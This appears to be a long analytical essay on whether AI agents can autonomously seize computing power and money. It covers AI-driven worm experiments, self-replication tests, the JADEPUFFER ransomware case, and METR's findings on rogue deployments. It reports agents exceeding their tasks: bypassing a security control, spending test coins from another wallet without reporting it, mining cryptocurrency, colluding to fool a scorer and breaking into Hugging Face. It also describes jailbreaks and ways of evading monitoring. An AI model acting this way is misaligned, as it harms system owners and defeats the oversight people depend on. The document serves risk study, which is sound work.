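Because these estimates are conditional and include a baseline, they measure marginal risk far better than a count of gangs that have used a chatbot. They are also very uncertain, since each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers already are. Most expected safeguards on the model to lower the risk, mainly by stopping less skilled attackers. Several doubted that a four-month head start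 for defenders would be enough. Millions of machines remained unpatched after Code Red and Conficker, which suggests that this doubt was justified.

AI may meet the condition sooner than the respondents thought. The median expert expected it to do so in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that is much better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti did not test Mythos, and when they wrote, nobody had released a version without strong safeguards. They find it hard to rule out that such a version would meet the condition, and they call the survey's dates conservative.

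It is less clear whether a criminal would want to release such a worm. By their estimates, WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. That is about $7,000 of damage for every dollar WannaCry brought in, and $1 million for every dollar from NotPetya. A criminal with an elite exploit could make money by selling it or, as CL0P did, by quietly using it to steal data from companies worth extorting. The people most likely to release a worm are those who don't need to make money from it, such as a government at war or a hacker who wants to see how far it will spread.

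## What can an AI agent do that a worm could not?

A worm carries its methods of attack with it, so an owner who closes the few holes they use is safe from that worm. An AI agent can examine a machine, guess where it is weak and write an attack for that weakness. If the attack fails, the agent can read the error message and try something else, as a human intruder would. Closing one hole would therefore stop one attack, but the agent could look for another hole.

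By 2025 researchers had shown pieces of this separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which one of Alibaba's Qwen models copied itself to another machine in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to that machine. In RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each, but it never had to carry out the whole sequence. Two studies from 2026 combined the break-in with the copying.

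### An AI worm on 33 machines

The preprint *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) describes a worm that uses a language model to plan its attacks. The researchers tested it on a sealed-off network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They had planted at least one weakness on each machine, such as a well-known software flaw, a default password or a badly configured service. The worm started with no information about any of them.

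The model was an open-weight one from 2025, meaning anyone can download it, and was small enough to run on one GPU. The researchers used it without retraining, inside a *harness*, ordinary software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools. The harness takes the model through fixed stages, from finding a machine to gaining administrator access and installing a copy. In each stage, the model proposes a plan, then checks it in a separate request against what has already failed. After several failures in a row, the harness makes the model try a different idea. The copies share the passwords they find and reserve their targets so that two of them don't attack the same machine.

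Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times for seven days each, without intervening. On average, it identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. In two runs it reached a seventh generation, counting each copy as one generation later than the copy that made it.

Single attempts failed more often than they succeeded. Over the 15 runs the worm made 954 attempts:

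- 785 found the right weakness.
- 346 went on to take full control of the machine.
- 306 ended with a working copy.

About one attempt in three worked from start to finish. Guan and colleagues report that 44% of all break-in attempts succeeded, but by their own counts that rate applies only to attempts that had already found the weakness. The rate for all attempts was 36%. In most of the failed break-ins, the model chose a sensible attack but wrote faulty code for it. The worm got as far as it did because other copies later tried something different on the same machine.

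Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. Its reference library included published descriptions of how to exploit these flaws, so it did not discover them itself. Older worms such as Slapper needed someone to write new code before they could use a new flaw, but this worm could work from text written for human readers. Owners had two months to install the patch that would have stopped WannaCry, and many didn't. A worm that can use a public notice within days would leave them much less time.

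### A worm's scale and a burglar's attention

According to Herley, attackers choose between a cheap method that they try on everybody and an expensive one that they tailor to each victim. Guan and colleagues argue that their worm "collapse[s] this trade-off". It tailors the attack to each machine, but each additional machine costs the attacker nothing because the model runs on GPUs that the worm has captured.

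The stolen GPUs are important to this argument because they let an agent run its own model instead of relying on a company's. The New York University ransomware prototype used about 70 cents' worth of a commercial model for each attack, while Storm's pharmacy spam brought in 9 cents per machine, so a criminal who paid for the model would lose money on ordinary home computers. The company that provides the model can also stop the attack. Trend Micro, a security company, notes that malware which gets its code from a hosted model stops working as soon as the provider revokes the key. Stolen access to a hosted model, known as LLMjacking, has the same weakness, but no provider can switch off a model that runs on a captured machine.

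When the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs the model there. On any other machine it installs only the harness, which sends prompts to a model running on a GPU elsewhere. A security camera can therefore host a copy of the worm even though it cannot run the model. If one GPU machine goes offline, the copies switch to another.

The main experiment did not fully test this arrangement. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so every copy of the worm in the 15 runs used a shared pool of GPUs they supplied. Five of the 33 machines stood in for machines with GPUs, but capturing one gave the worm no computing power. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm installed and started the model in 22 of 32 attempts. Each part worked separately, but Guan and colleagues have not reported a week-long run in which the worm used only stolen computing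 power. They acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might spread more slowly.

Infecting each machine also takes time, even if it costs no money. A single machine infected with Slammer sent out thousands of copies a second, but all the copies of the AI worm together made about 64 attempts in a week, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. The AI worm took about five days to reach half of the network, or about 17 machines. Its growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, whereas the spread equation predicts exponential growth at the start. Because the network was so small, it is hard to tell whether the copies were short of computing power or running out of machines that were easy to infect.

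Guan's worm was only partly like a targeted attacker. It fitted its methods to each machine's weakness, but it attacked whatever it could reach, without assessing what the machine was worth to anybody. A targeted attacker like Conti also picks victims who are worth the trouble. The researchers suggest that a state could add target selection to such a worm.

### An easy network

The network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody responded to the attack. Every machine could reach every other one, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case, since many companies divide their networks to slow intruders. These conditions made the worm look more dangerous than it would be in a well-run company.

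Other choices, which a criminal would have no reason to copy, made it look less dangerous. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, so it left obvious traces that security software could look for. They also used a small model that was not the best of its kind, and better models write fewer faulty programs.

The planted weaknesses probably matter most, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each copy tries n machines before somebody removes it, that a share v of those machines has a weakness it can use, and that an attempt on such a machine works with probability p. The average number of new copies that each copy makes is

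R = n × v × p

The outbreak grows only while each copy makes more than one new copy on average (R > 1). In the experiment, every machine had a usable weakness (v = 1) and about 32% of attempts succeeded (p ≈ 0.32), so a copy had to try slightly more than three machines on average to replace itself. If only one machine in 20 had a usable weakness, it would have to try about 62, nearly as many attempts as all the copies together made in a week. Code Red lost almost no time on a failed attempt, but an agent that spends hours on a machine with no usable weakness gives defenders those hours to respond.

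This is a rough guide, because a better agent might recognise a hopeless target quickly and faster GPUs would raise n. But applying the result from a network where v was 1 to a company's network requires knowing v there. The result also doesn't show how quickly defenders would find the copies.

The model relied partly on human work. During development it kept making mistakes when it installed itself on unfamiliar machines, so the researchers wrote tools that do most of this work, and 88% of the captured machines then received a working copy. People also set the order of the stages in advance. The model itself attacked each machine and made repairs when an installation went wrong. On a few occasions it also rewrote the worm's own code to get past a security control, which nobody had told it to do. These changes could not let the worm out, because the researchers had placed the barriers around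 the experiment outside the machines it could take over.

### Copying a whole model

Air and colleagues, at the American group Palisade Research, tested the copying more directly. Their agent had to break into a server, find login details there and install the harness, instructions and model *weights* (the billions of numbers set by training) needed to run a second agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

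| Model that carried out the attack | Released | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | – | 19% | 7% |
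| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 33% | 27% |

*From Air and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their counts. Between 36 and 127 runs per model.*

Only the Qwen models reproduced themselves in the full sense. The Claude and GPT models installed the larger Qwen model instead, because their own weights stay on their makers' servers. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could break into a server and set up another developer's model.

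Refusals strongly affected some of the results. GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen model each refused the task in more than half of their runs. Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model, because an attacker who runs it can rephrase the request as often as necessary or alter the software around the model.

Installing the model was harder than breaking in. When it didn't refuse, the larger Qwen model took full control of the server in 64% of runs, but it went on to find the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. Classic worms didn't have this problem, because each copy was a few hundred or a few thousand bytes and needed almost no setup.

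Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, gave the smaller Qwen model instructions once on the first machine, and then left it alone. The model broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. Each of the three target machines had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

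The researchers made this easier by giving each server a single simple flaw and no defences, and by giving each machine the address of the next, so no copy had to search for a target. In a laboratory version with the larger Qwen model, the second and third links of the chain worked in only 9% and 6% of runs. At 6%, a copy would have to try about 17 equally easy servers, on average, to produce one new copy.

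### Too heavy to move?

Outside experts doubt that a large model could spread unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School calls the Palisade agent "a worm with a planner attached" and puts the file it copies at about 119 gigabytes. That is more than 300 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 16 minutes, and a company that monitors its network should notice the traffic. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos cannot feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too much hardware.

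The objection is strong for the largest models and weaker for small ones. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single GPU, and it succeeded more often than the larger Qwen model and as often as GPT-5.4. Guan's worm needs to copy its model only to machines with GPUs, and it installs much less on the others. Some of the agents in the Palisade study avoided copying the weights between machines. They found the Qwen weights on Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, and downloaded them from there. The download is still very large, but in a company that works with AI it might look like ordinary work.

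Even small models need a GPU with a lot of memory, which limits where such a worm can run. The cameras and routers that Mirai infected could not run one. On the network of a company without GPUs, the worm could install only copies without a model. Those copies would have to send their queries to an outside machine, and defenders could look for that connection and cut it. The worm would depend on scarce machines much as older botnets depended on their control servers, although a worm that had captured many GPUs would be harder to cut off.

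### JADEPUFFER

The researchers ran these experiments on machines they controlled. On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported an attack on a real database and claimed it was the first ransomware operation that a language model had carried out from start to finish. Clark (2026) named the attacker JADEPUFFER.

The agent got in through a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that had not been patched against a known flaw. It searched that server for passwords and keys, then attacked its main target, a separate database server on the internet. It created an administrator account for itself there, but its first login failed. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible reasons at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure it sent a correction that replaced the faulty account, and the login worked 11 seconds later.

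The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and went on to delete entire databases. According to a comment in its code, it had backed up the data first, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

The attack was poorly set up for extortion. The agent generated a random key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so on Clark's account the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. NotPetya's victims had been in the same position. The payment address in the ransom note is used as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. It would have appeared many times in a language model's training data, and the model could easily have reproduced it. The address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years. Clark can't rule out that the attacker owns it, but it would be a strange coincidence if the attacker's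 own address were also the best-known example. A victim who paid would probably have sent the money to someone unconnected with the attack. Clark does not report that anyone paid.

Clark has good evidence that a model wrote the attack. The attack consisted of more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining the reasons for each step, which people rarely write in code they will use once. No person could plausibly have diagnosed the failed login and written the correction in 31 seconds. The agent also reacted to text that somebody had planted on the Langflow server for an intruder to read. This suggests that Sysdig was running the server as a decoy, which would explain how the company recorded so much.

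Juraj Janosik of ESET told the Hindustan Times that there was no evidence that the agent chose its target, and that a human most likely did. AInauten's *The ‘first’ AI-run ransomware attack still needed a human* reports that Clark later said a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers behind the operation and supplied previously stolen credentials. His report had noted that the agent used a database password that Sysdig never saw it find.

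Sysdig sells security software and gains from alarm about new threats. ESET and Expel sell it too, and Expel analyst Aaron Walton also played the case down. He pointed out that a person still directs the model and that the person in this case seemed unskilled, according to Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. The companies mostly agree about what happened but disagree about how worried to be.

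The attacker soon became more competent. Later in July, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported a second attack through the same Langflow server, with the same contact address for victims. The attacker now had a purpose-built ransomware program that looks for about 180 types of file, including trained AI models. Clark estimates that rebuilding one such model costs $75,000 to $500,000, which would give an owner without backups a reason to pay. The program also uses Young and Yung's public-key method, so this time the attacker could probably restore a victim's files.

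When the agent failed to download this program, it spent about five and a half minutes building another way to deliver it, fixing a fault with each new version. The ransomware itself followed a fixed procedure, as ransomware did ten years earlier. Clark saw no sign of stolen data in this attack and again reports no payment.

The AI worm was far slower than Slammer, but JADEPUFFER was much faster than Conti's staff. The comparison with human attackers is more relevant to a company that faces human-operated ransomware. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, quotes Heath Renfrow of the recovery firm Fenix24, who warns that defenders lose time if an agent can do in minutes what took an experienced intruder several hours.

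### The share of the work left to people

Spies have used agents in a similar way. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which had got around Claude's restrictions and used Claude Code to break into organisations. According to Guan and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's account, the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, including writing exploits, collecting passwords and copying data out. People stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign.

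If those percentages measure working time, the same number of people could run five to ten times as many operations as before. But the figures are Anthropic's own estimate, and the share of tasks may be a poor measure of the share of time, because people still made the decisions, and even a few decisions can take a long time. Spying is also easier than extortion in one respect, because spies are finished once they have the data and don't need anyone to pay for it.

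In a second case, an attacker used commercial coding assistants to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Shivam in *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*. The attacker got the model to help by claiming that a legitimate security firm had permission to test the agencies' systems.

Tests on whole networks make these accounts easier to believe. Guan and colleagues cite two agents, Incalmo and ARTEMIS. Incalmo succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated networks, and ARTEMIS did better than nine of ten professional testers on a real organisation's network. Both agents moved between machines, but neither copied itself, and both relied on large commercial models that their providers could have switched off.

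### Negotiation, cash-out and upkeep

In real attacks, AI agents have broken into machines and changed their approach after a failure. They have installed working copies of themselves only in experiments, on machines where researchers had planted weaknesses.

No agent in these cases has negotiated a ransom and collected it. In its second ransom note, JADEPUFFER told victims to send an email and promised instructions within 48 hours, so a person may well have been waiting to answer. A language model can write such emails, but it would also have to prove that it could restore the files, judge how much the victim could afford and keep its promises well enough for the next victim to believe them. JADEPUFFER's first attack, with its lost key and borrowed payment address, failed before these problems came up.

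Cashing out is just as untested. Neither experiment gave the agent any money to spend, and nobody has reported JADEPUFFER moving a payment through an exchange. Guan's worm doesn't need to cash out to get computing power, because it runs on the GPUs it captures. That makes computing power the easiest resource for such a program to sustain itself with. But it can't pay for a domain name or a rented server with a captured GPU, and the owner can take the GPU back by switching it off.

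The longest experiment lasted a week, but booters and mining campaigns needed upkeep for months. An agent that can diagnose a failed login might also notice that a mining pool was rejecting its work after the hash function changed, then find and install the new software. If so, it could take over much of that upkeep. Neither Guan's worm nor Palisade's agents had to do any upkeep, because nobody patched a machine, changed a password or shut down a server during their runs.

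## Is autonomous resource acquisition an old fact or a new threshold?

Someone who knows about Code Red, Storm and Conti could reasonably ask what is new about an AI agent that breaks into servers. The argument that nothing is new has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Software took computing power and money on a large scale before generative AI.
2. This is what people who study AI risk mean by autonomous resource acquisition.
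3. So an AI system that does it crosses no new line.

The first premise is plainly true of computing power. Code Red infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours with no further instructions from its author. The premise is less true of money, because people nearly always did the last part of the work. WannaCry spread by itself and brought in about $140,000, whereas Conti's staff and affiliates took $180 million in a year.

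To see where an AI agent differs, one can put the earlier four questions about autonomy to each kind of attacker.

| | Worm (Code Red) | Botnet (Storm) | Ransomware crew (Conti) | 2026 agent (JADEPUFFER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the goal | Its author | Its operators | The group's managers | A person |
| Changes the method | A programmer, by releasing a new version | Its operators | Hackers, programmers and testers | The agent |
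| Maintains the system | Nobody | Its operators | Salaried staff | Apparently a person |
| Receives the proceeds | Nobody, as there were none | Its operators and a pharmacy business | The group and its affiliates | Nobody, as far as anyone has reported |

People chose the goal in all four cases. The agent differs from the others only in the second row. When its login to a database failed, JADEPUFFER worked out why and sent a correction within 31 seconds. Code Red would have gone on to the next address, and Conti would have needed one of its hackers to investigate.

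### Two meanings of "autonomous"

METR's 2024 definition of autonomous replication and adaptation describes an agent that can acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and adapt to novel challenges. Code Red could only acquire resources. Storm relied on its operators to manage its machines and write its updates. Conficker kept spreading after its operators had left, but it never found a new way into a machine.

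Researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley set a stricter standard in March 2026. According to the ITWeb opinion article *Self-sovereign AI agents*, they call an agent self-sovereign if it earns revenue, keeps the money in a wallet whose keys it holds, buys its own computing power and copies itself to persist. No program from before generative AI is known to have done all four. Mining malware earned revenue, and some of it spread by itself, but a person held the keys to the wallet.

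The second premise is therefore false as stated. Decades of worms show that software can take resources without anyone acting against each victim, but not that it can carry on once its method stops working, the ability METR's definition adds.

A defender of the argument could point to the ransomware crews in the third column of the table. They adapt, evade the police and live off what they steal, so the world has long had to deal with thieves who do everything in METR's definition. This is a better argument, and a victim may not care whether a person or a program encrypted the files. But those crews were limited largely by their reliance on people. Conti's junior staff burned out, and LockBit lost affiliates once the police had its records. If software could do the same work, the crime might look familiar to victims but grow well beyond its old size.

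### Small rogue deployments

METR has also studied *rogue deployments*, which require much less of an AI system. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents only have to run on computers that nobody assigned to them, without necessarily earning anything or leaving the company that built them.

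The study covered the four weeks from 16 February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write before acting, and to private information about how the companies use and monitor agents. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

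A small deployment could still involve a lot of computing power by the standards of older malware. In a video about the findings, Wiblin (2026) says that an agent at Anthropic might have been able to set up enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of an existing frontier model (one of the most capable available). None of Mirai's 600,000 cameras and routers could have run such a model. An agent inside an AI company is already close to the hardware it needs, so the number of machines it takes over is a poor measure of what it has gained.

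Poor judgement held the agents back more than a lack of technical skill. They could finish programming projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if they could easily check their progress. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models could barely distinguish between them. According to Wiblin, the researcher expected Anthropic to catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most.

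The companies took part voluntarily, on terms that let them redact private information and withdraw without METR disclosing it. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. It stands by its conclusions, but expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

### Coins, credits and GPUs

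Whether agents could take resources without permission depends partly on their ability. Several have already done so on a small scale without being told to.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR found most of the cases in its own tests and in public documents, and it can't rule out much worse ones that companies missed or didn't disclose.

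Some of this behaviour is close to ordinary corner-cutting. Wiblin describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. Opus noted that the scoring covered only the final output, then searched the internet for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead.

In another case, an OpenAI model spent test cryptocurrency from someone else's wallet. Its task was to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get it working on Sepolia, a public network where developers test Ethereum software. Transactions on Sepolia require a fee in test coins, which have little or no real value. The model tried to get free coins and failed. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, it then searched 362 wallets whose recovery phrases were publicly known and found one with enough coins. It briefly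 considered whether spending them was ethical, decided that they were effectively abandoned, and paid the fee. Its final report did not mention where the coins came from.

Journalists weren't sure what to call this. Dent (2026), in *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, puts "stole" in quotation marks, while Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, uses "robbed" without them. The loss was trivial, but the delay in discovering it is more worrying. The model spent the coins without permission on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI didn't find out until 25 September.

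The case that most resembles older crime involves ROME, an open-source coding agent based on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. During training, ROME practised tasks in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by ROME's developers, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

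The developers first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, so the developers compared the times of the alerts with records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic occurred during episodes when the agent was running code. The agent had opened a connection from one of the servers to an outside address and used some of the GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

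The purpose of the mining is unclear. Mined coins would not help an agent pass a programming exercise, whereas test coins let OpenAI's model finish its job. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training by trial and error, but this explains little because something is instrumental only if it serves a goal, and they don't identify one. They report no wallet and no amount mined, so we can't tell who would have received the coins or whether there were any. ROME also used hardware that its developers had already given it, rather than taking over someone else's.

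The firewall detected the activity. As a longer-term remedy, the developers built tasks with hidden opportunities to misbehave and trained the model further on examples in which the agent avoided them. The case is useful but limited evidence that an agent can start mining without instructions, because it rests on about a page written by the agent's developers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Far more evidence is available about OpenAI's agents and the AI-model website Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same month, after two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

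OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw in question could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

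The agents found one another through Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to all the sandboxes. They could leave traces there that other agents could read, and they used it as a message board. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to gain information for the others.

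The attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, grew out of this project. According to OpenAI, the agents expected the site to hold models, data and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR found that they seemed more interested in learning how the scorer worked than in stealing answers, since many already knew their tasks were impossible. They were trying to defeat a check that did not exist, because OpenAI had never switched on a scorer that looked at their methods.

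The agents took a great deal along the way:

- access to the internet, which OpenAI had tried to block
- login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public
- a container (a walled-off software environment) that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, which they used to relay traffic
- the ability to run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers
- administrator-level access to a connected cluster of computers, four private code repositories and some private data

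OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single server to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. One agent also wrote a program that made captured servers check a public dataset on Hugging Face for new commands, much as the Hybris worm had fetched its updates from public newsgroups. For a short time, the agents were in effect operating a small botnet that nobody had asked them to build.

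OpenAI took a long time to stop the agents. On 27 June, before the main incident, a security tool had raised an alarm about earlier agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to end the test. After the agents' activity brought Artifactory down on 4 July, OpenAI removed the login details they had been sharing and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents began reaching the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

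By 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its models with the attack until 20 July, the day after agents took over part of its internal systems and set off another alarm. Some of those agents used a different model. They found signing keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then disabled 311 message-board repositories, removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents, and stopped all training and use of the persistent model on 25 July.

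METR's account leaves out the later break-ins on OpenAI's own systems because OpenAI set the dates it covered. The investigators also had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. Still, the two reports agree on the main events, while ROME has no similar corroboration.

### What nobody had decided

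The third claim in the old-fact argument, that an AI system crosses no new line by taking resources, is hard to defend after July 2026. Morris decided to release his worm, and Conti's staff decided which companies to attack. In the Hugging Face attack, people set the agents a hacking test, and the agents themselves decided to attack a real company to pass it.

Older programs also did things their makers didn't want. Shoch and Hupp's worm crashed 100 machines at Xerox, and Morris's worm spread much further than he planned. But those programs followed instructions whose results someone had misjudged. OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task, and many joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

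The agents also got past a defence that would have stopped a worm until someone wrote new code for it. When OpenAI closed the first route to the internet, agents found another within days, in software that OpenAI had just inspected. This meets the standard for *autonomous acquisition* set out at the beginning of this history, because the agents took resources while choosing and revising their method without a human.

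It was not *self-sustaining acquisition*. ITWeb points out that the agents earned nothing, held no money and bought no computing power. That test is slightly unfair, since botnets don't buy their computers either. More importantly, although the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, the models that did all their reasoning ran on OpenAI's machines, and the company could end the activity by shutting them down.

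The known incidents also don't show agents gathering resources for their own future. In its June progress report, before the attack on Hugging Face, METR wrote that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Agents had broken rules, sometimes badly, to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. The July agents fit that pattern. An agent that steals to pass a test has less reason to continue once the test is over, though on an impossible task it may not stop until someone ends the run.

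### If crime is still a human business

The record of botnets and ransomware supports a reassuring view of autonomous resource acquisition. Automated crime always ran into limits that had little to do with breaking into computers, and the AI systems that have misbehaved so far ended up under control.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, come closest to this position. Their search of underground forums found little sign of AI transforming crime. They write that scenarios in which an AI system breaks out and seizes computers and money "seem to be science fiction", and they suspect that such talk helps large AI companies attract investment and shape regulation in their favour. They think the boring work of administration, cashing out and dealing with customers still limits how far criminals can grow.

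They acknowledge that a few unreleased models had escaped from sandboxes during testing, but say that publicly available models had not shown this ability. That distinction has since weakened, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, also took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where one of its agents ran code on a production server. It played a smaller role than the internal model, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that ordinary users face. Hughes and colleagues' later forum search ended on 10 July, the day before the attack began, and a criminal forum was unlikely to mention it anyway.

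To make the reassuring view convincing, its supporters would have to show that someone other than the company running an agent can contain it. OpenAI and ROME's developers owned or controlled the computers running their models, and they wanted the behaviour to stop. A criminal running an open-weight model on captured GPUs would not want to stop it. The AI-driven worm described earlier was built to run such a model on captured GPUs, though it has spread only on a closed network of deliberately weakened machines.

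They would also have to show that the business side of crime stays difficult after people have seriously tried to give it to agents. The forum evidence up to the end of 2025 mostly shows that criminals had hardly tried. A useful measure would be the number of people behind each million dollars of ransom. A single Conti manager paid 81 people. The case that crime is a human business will be much stronger if successful gangs still need comparable teams after several years of access to capable agents. It will have failed if a few people can earn what Conti did, even if a person still chooses every victim.

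### If the weak targets are already there

The same history can look alarming. Computers have been easy to capture for decades, and criminals have built markets for nearly everything they need. On this view, an AI agent would only need to use what is already for sale or poorly secured, without inventing a new kind of crime.

Some of the evidence supports this view. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly by using login details that people had left in public, and JADEPUFFER entered through a server whose owner had not fixed a known flaw. An agent with $5,000 could buy access to 11 companies' networks at the average price of $439 each.

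Criminals are also combining these capabilities in a single AI agent. In the summer of 2026, Symantec's researchers captured the full instructions for one such agent by running a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent was meant to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that it had about 74 tools for tasks such as finding targets, stealing passwords, running botnets and reinfecting machines that their owners had cleaned. Its instructions also covered installing cryptocurrency miners. The agent ran on other people's AI models, using stolen keys or unprotected services, so the victims paid for its model use.

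According to Symantec, none of the individual techniques is new, but combining them lowers the skill an attacker needs. This supports the claim that old methods are enough to build such an agent. It is much weaker evidence of how well the agent works, because the decoy recorded the instructions without running the tools. A person would still set the agent's goal and presumably collect the coins.

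ITWeb argues that the remaining distance to a self-funding agent is "procurement, not research". Payment systems for software exist, agents can earn money online, and an agent could spend its earnings on rented computers. Each part may be available, but the agent must also earn at least as much as it spends on those computers. In Sysdig's tests, mining Monero on rented machines returned about 2 cents per dollar, so an agent would need a business that earned about 50 times as much per dollar to break even. Legitimate work did not close that gap in a test that Wiblin describes. Claude Opus 4.7 received $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, and it earned nothing in four runs.

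Four runs of one model are a small sample. An agent could also avoid paying rent by hijacking computers, but it would then face the problem that limited Mirai, which lost infected devices whenever they restarted. The agent would have to capture machines with suitable GPUs at least as fast as their owners noticed and took them back. Such machines are scarcer than cameras, and a company that pays thousands of dollars for computing has more reason to look for an intruder than somebody whose camera still works.

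Existing markets might not help an AI newcomer much either. Access to company networks is oversupplied, so an agent that bought some would have to compete with other buyers to make money from it. Sellers often cheat, and an agent that was bad at judging opponents would be easy to cheat.

Those who hold the worrying view would therefore have to show an agent that turns access into money and uses the money, or the machines it captures, to keep itself running for months without human help while defenders try to remove it. Another break-in would not be enough, since break-ins were never scarce. The agent might not have to make a profit by human standards. It would pay for computing but not for rent or wages, so it could survive on an income too small for Conti's lowest-paid tester to live on.
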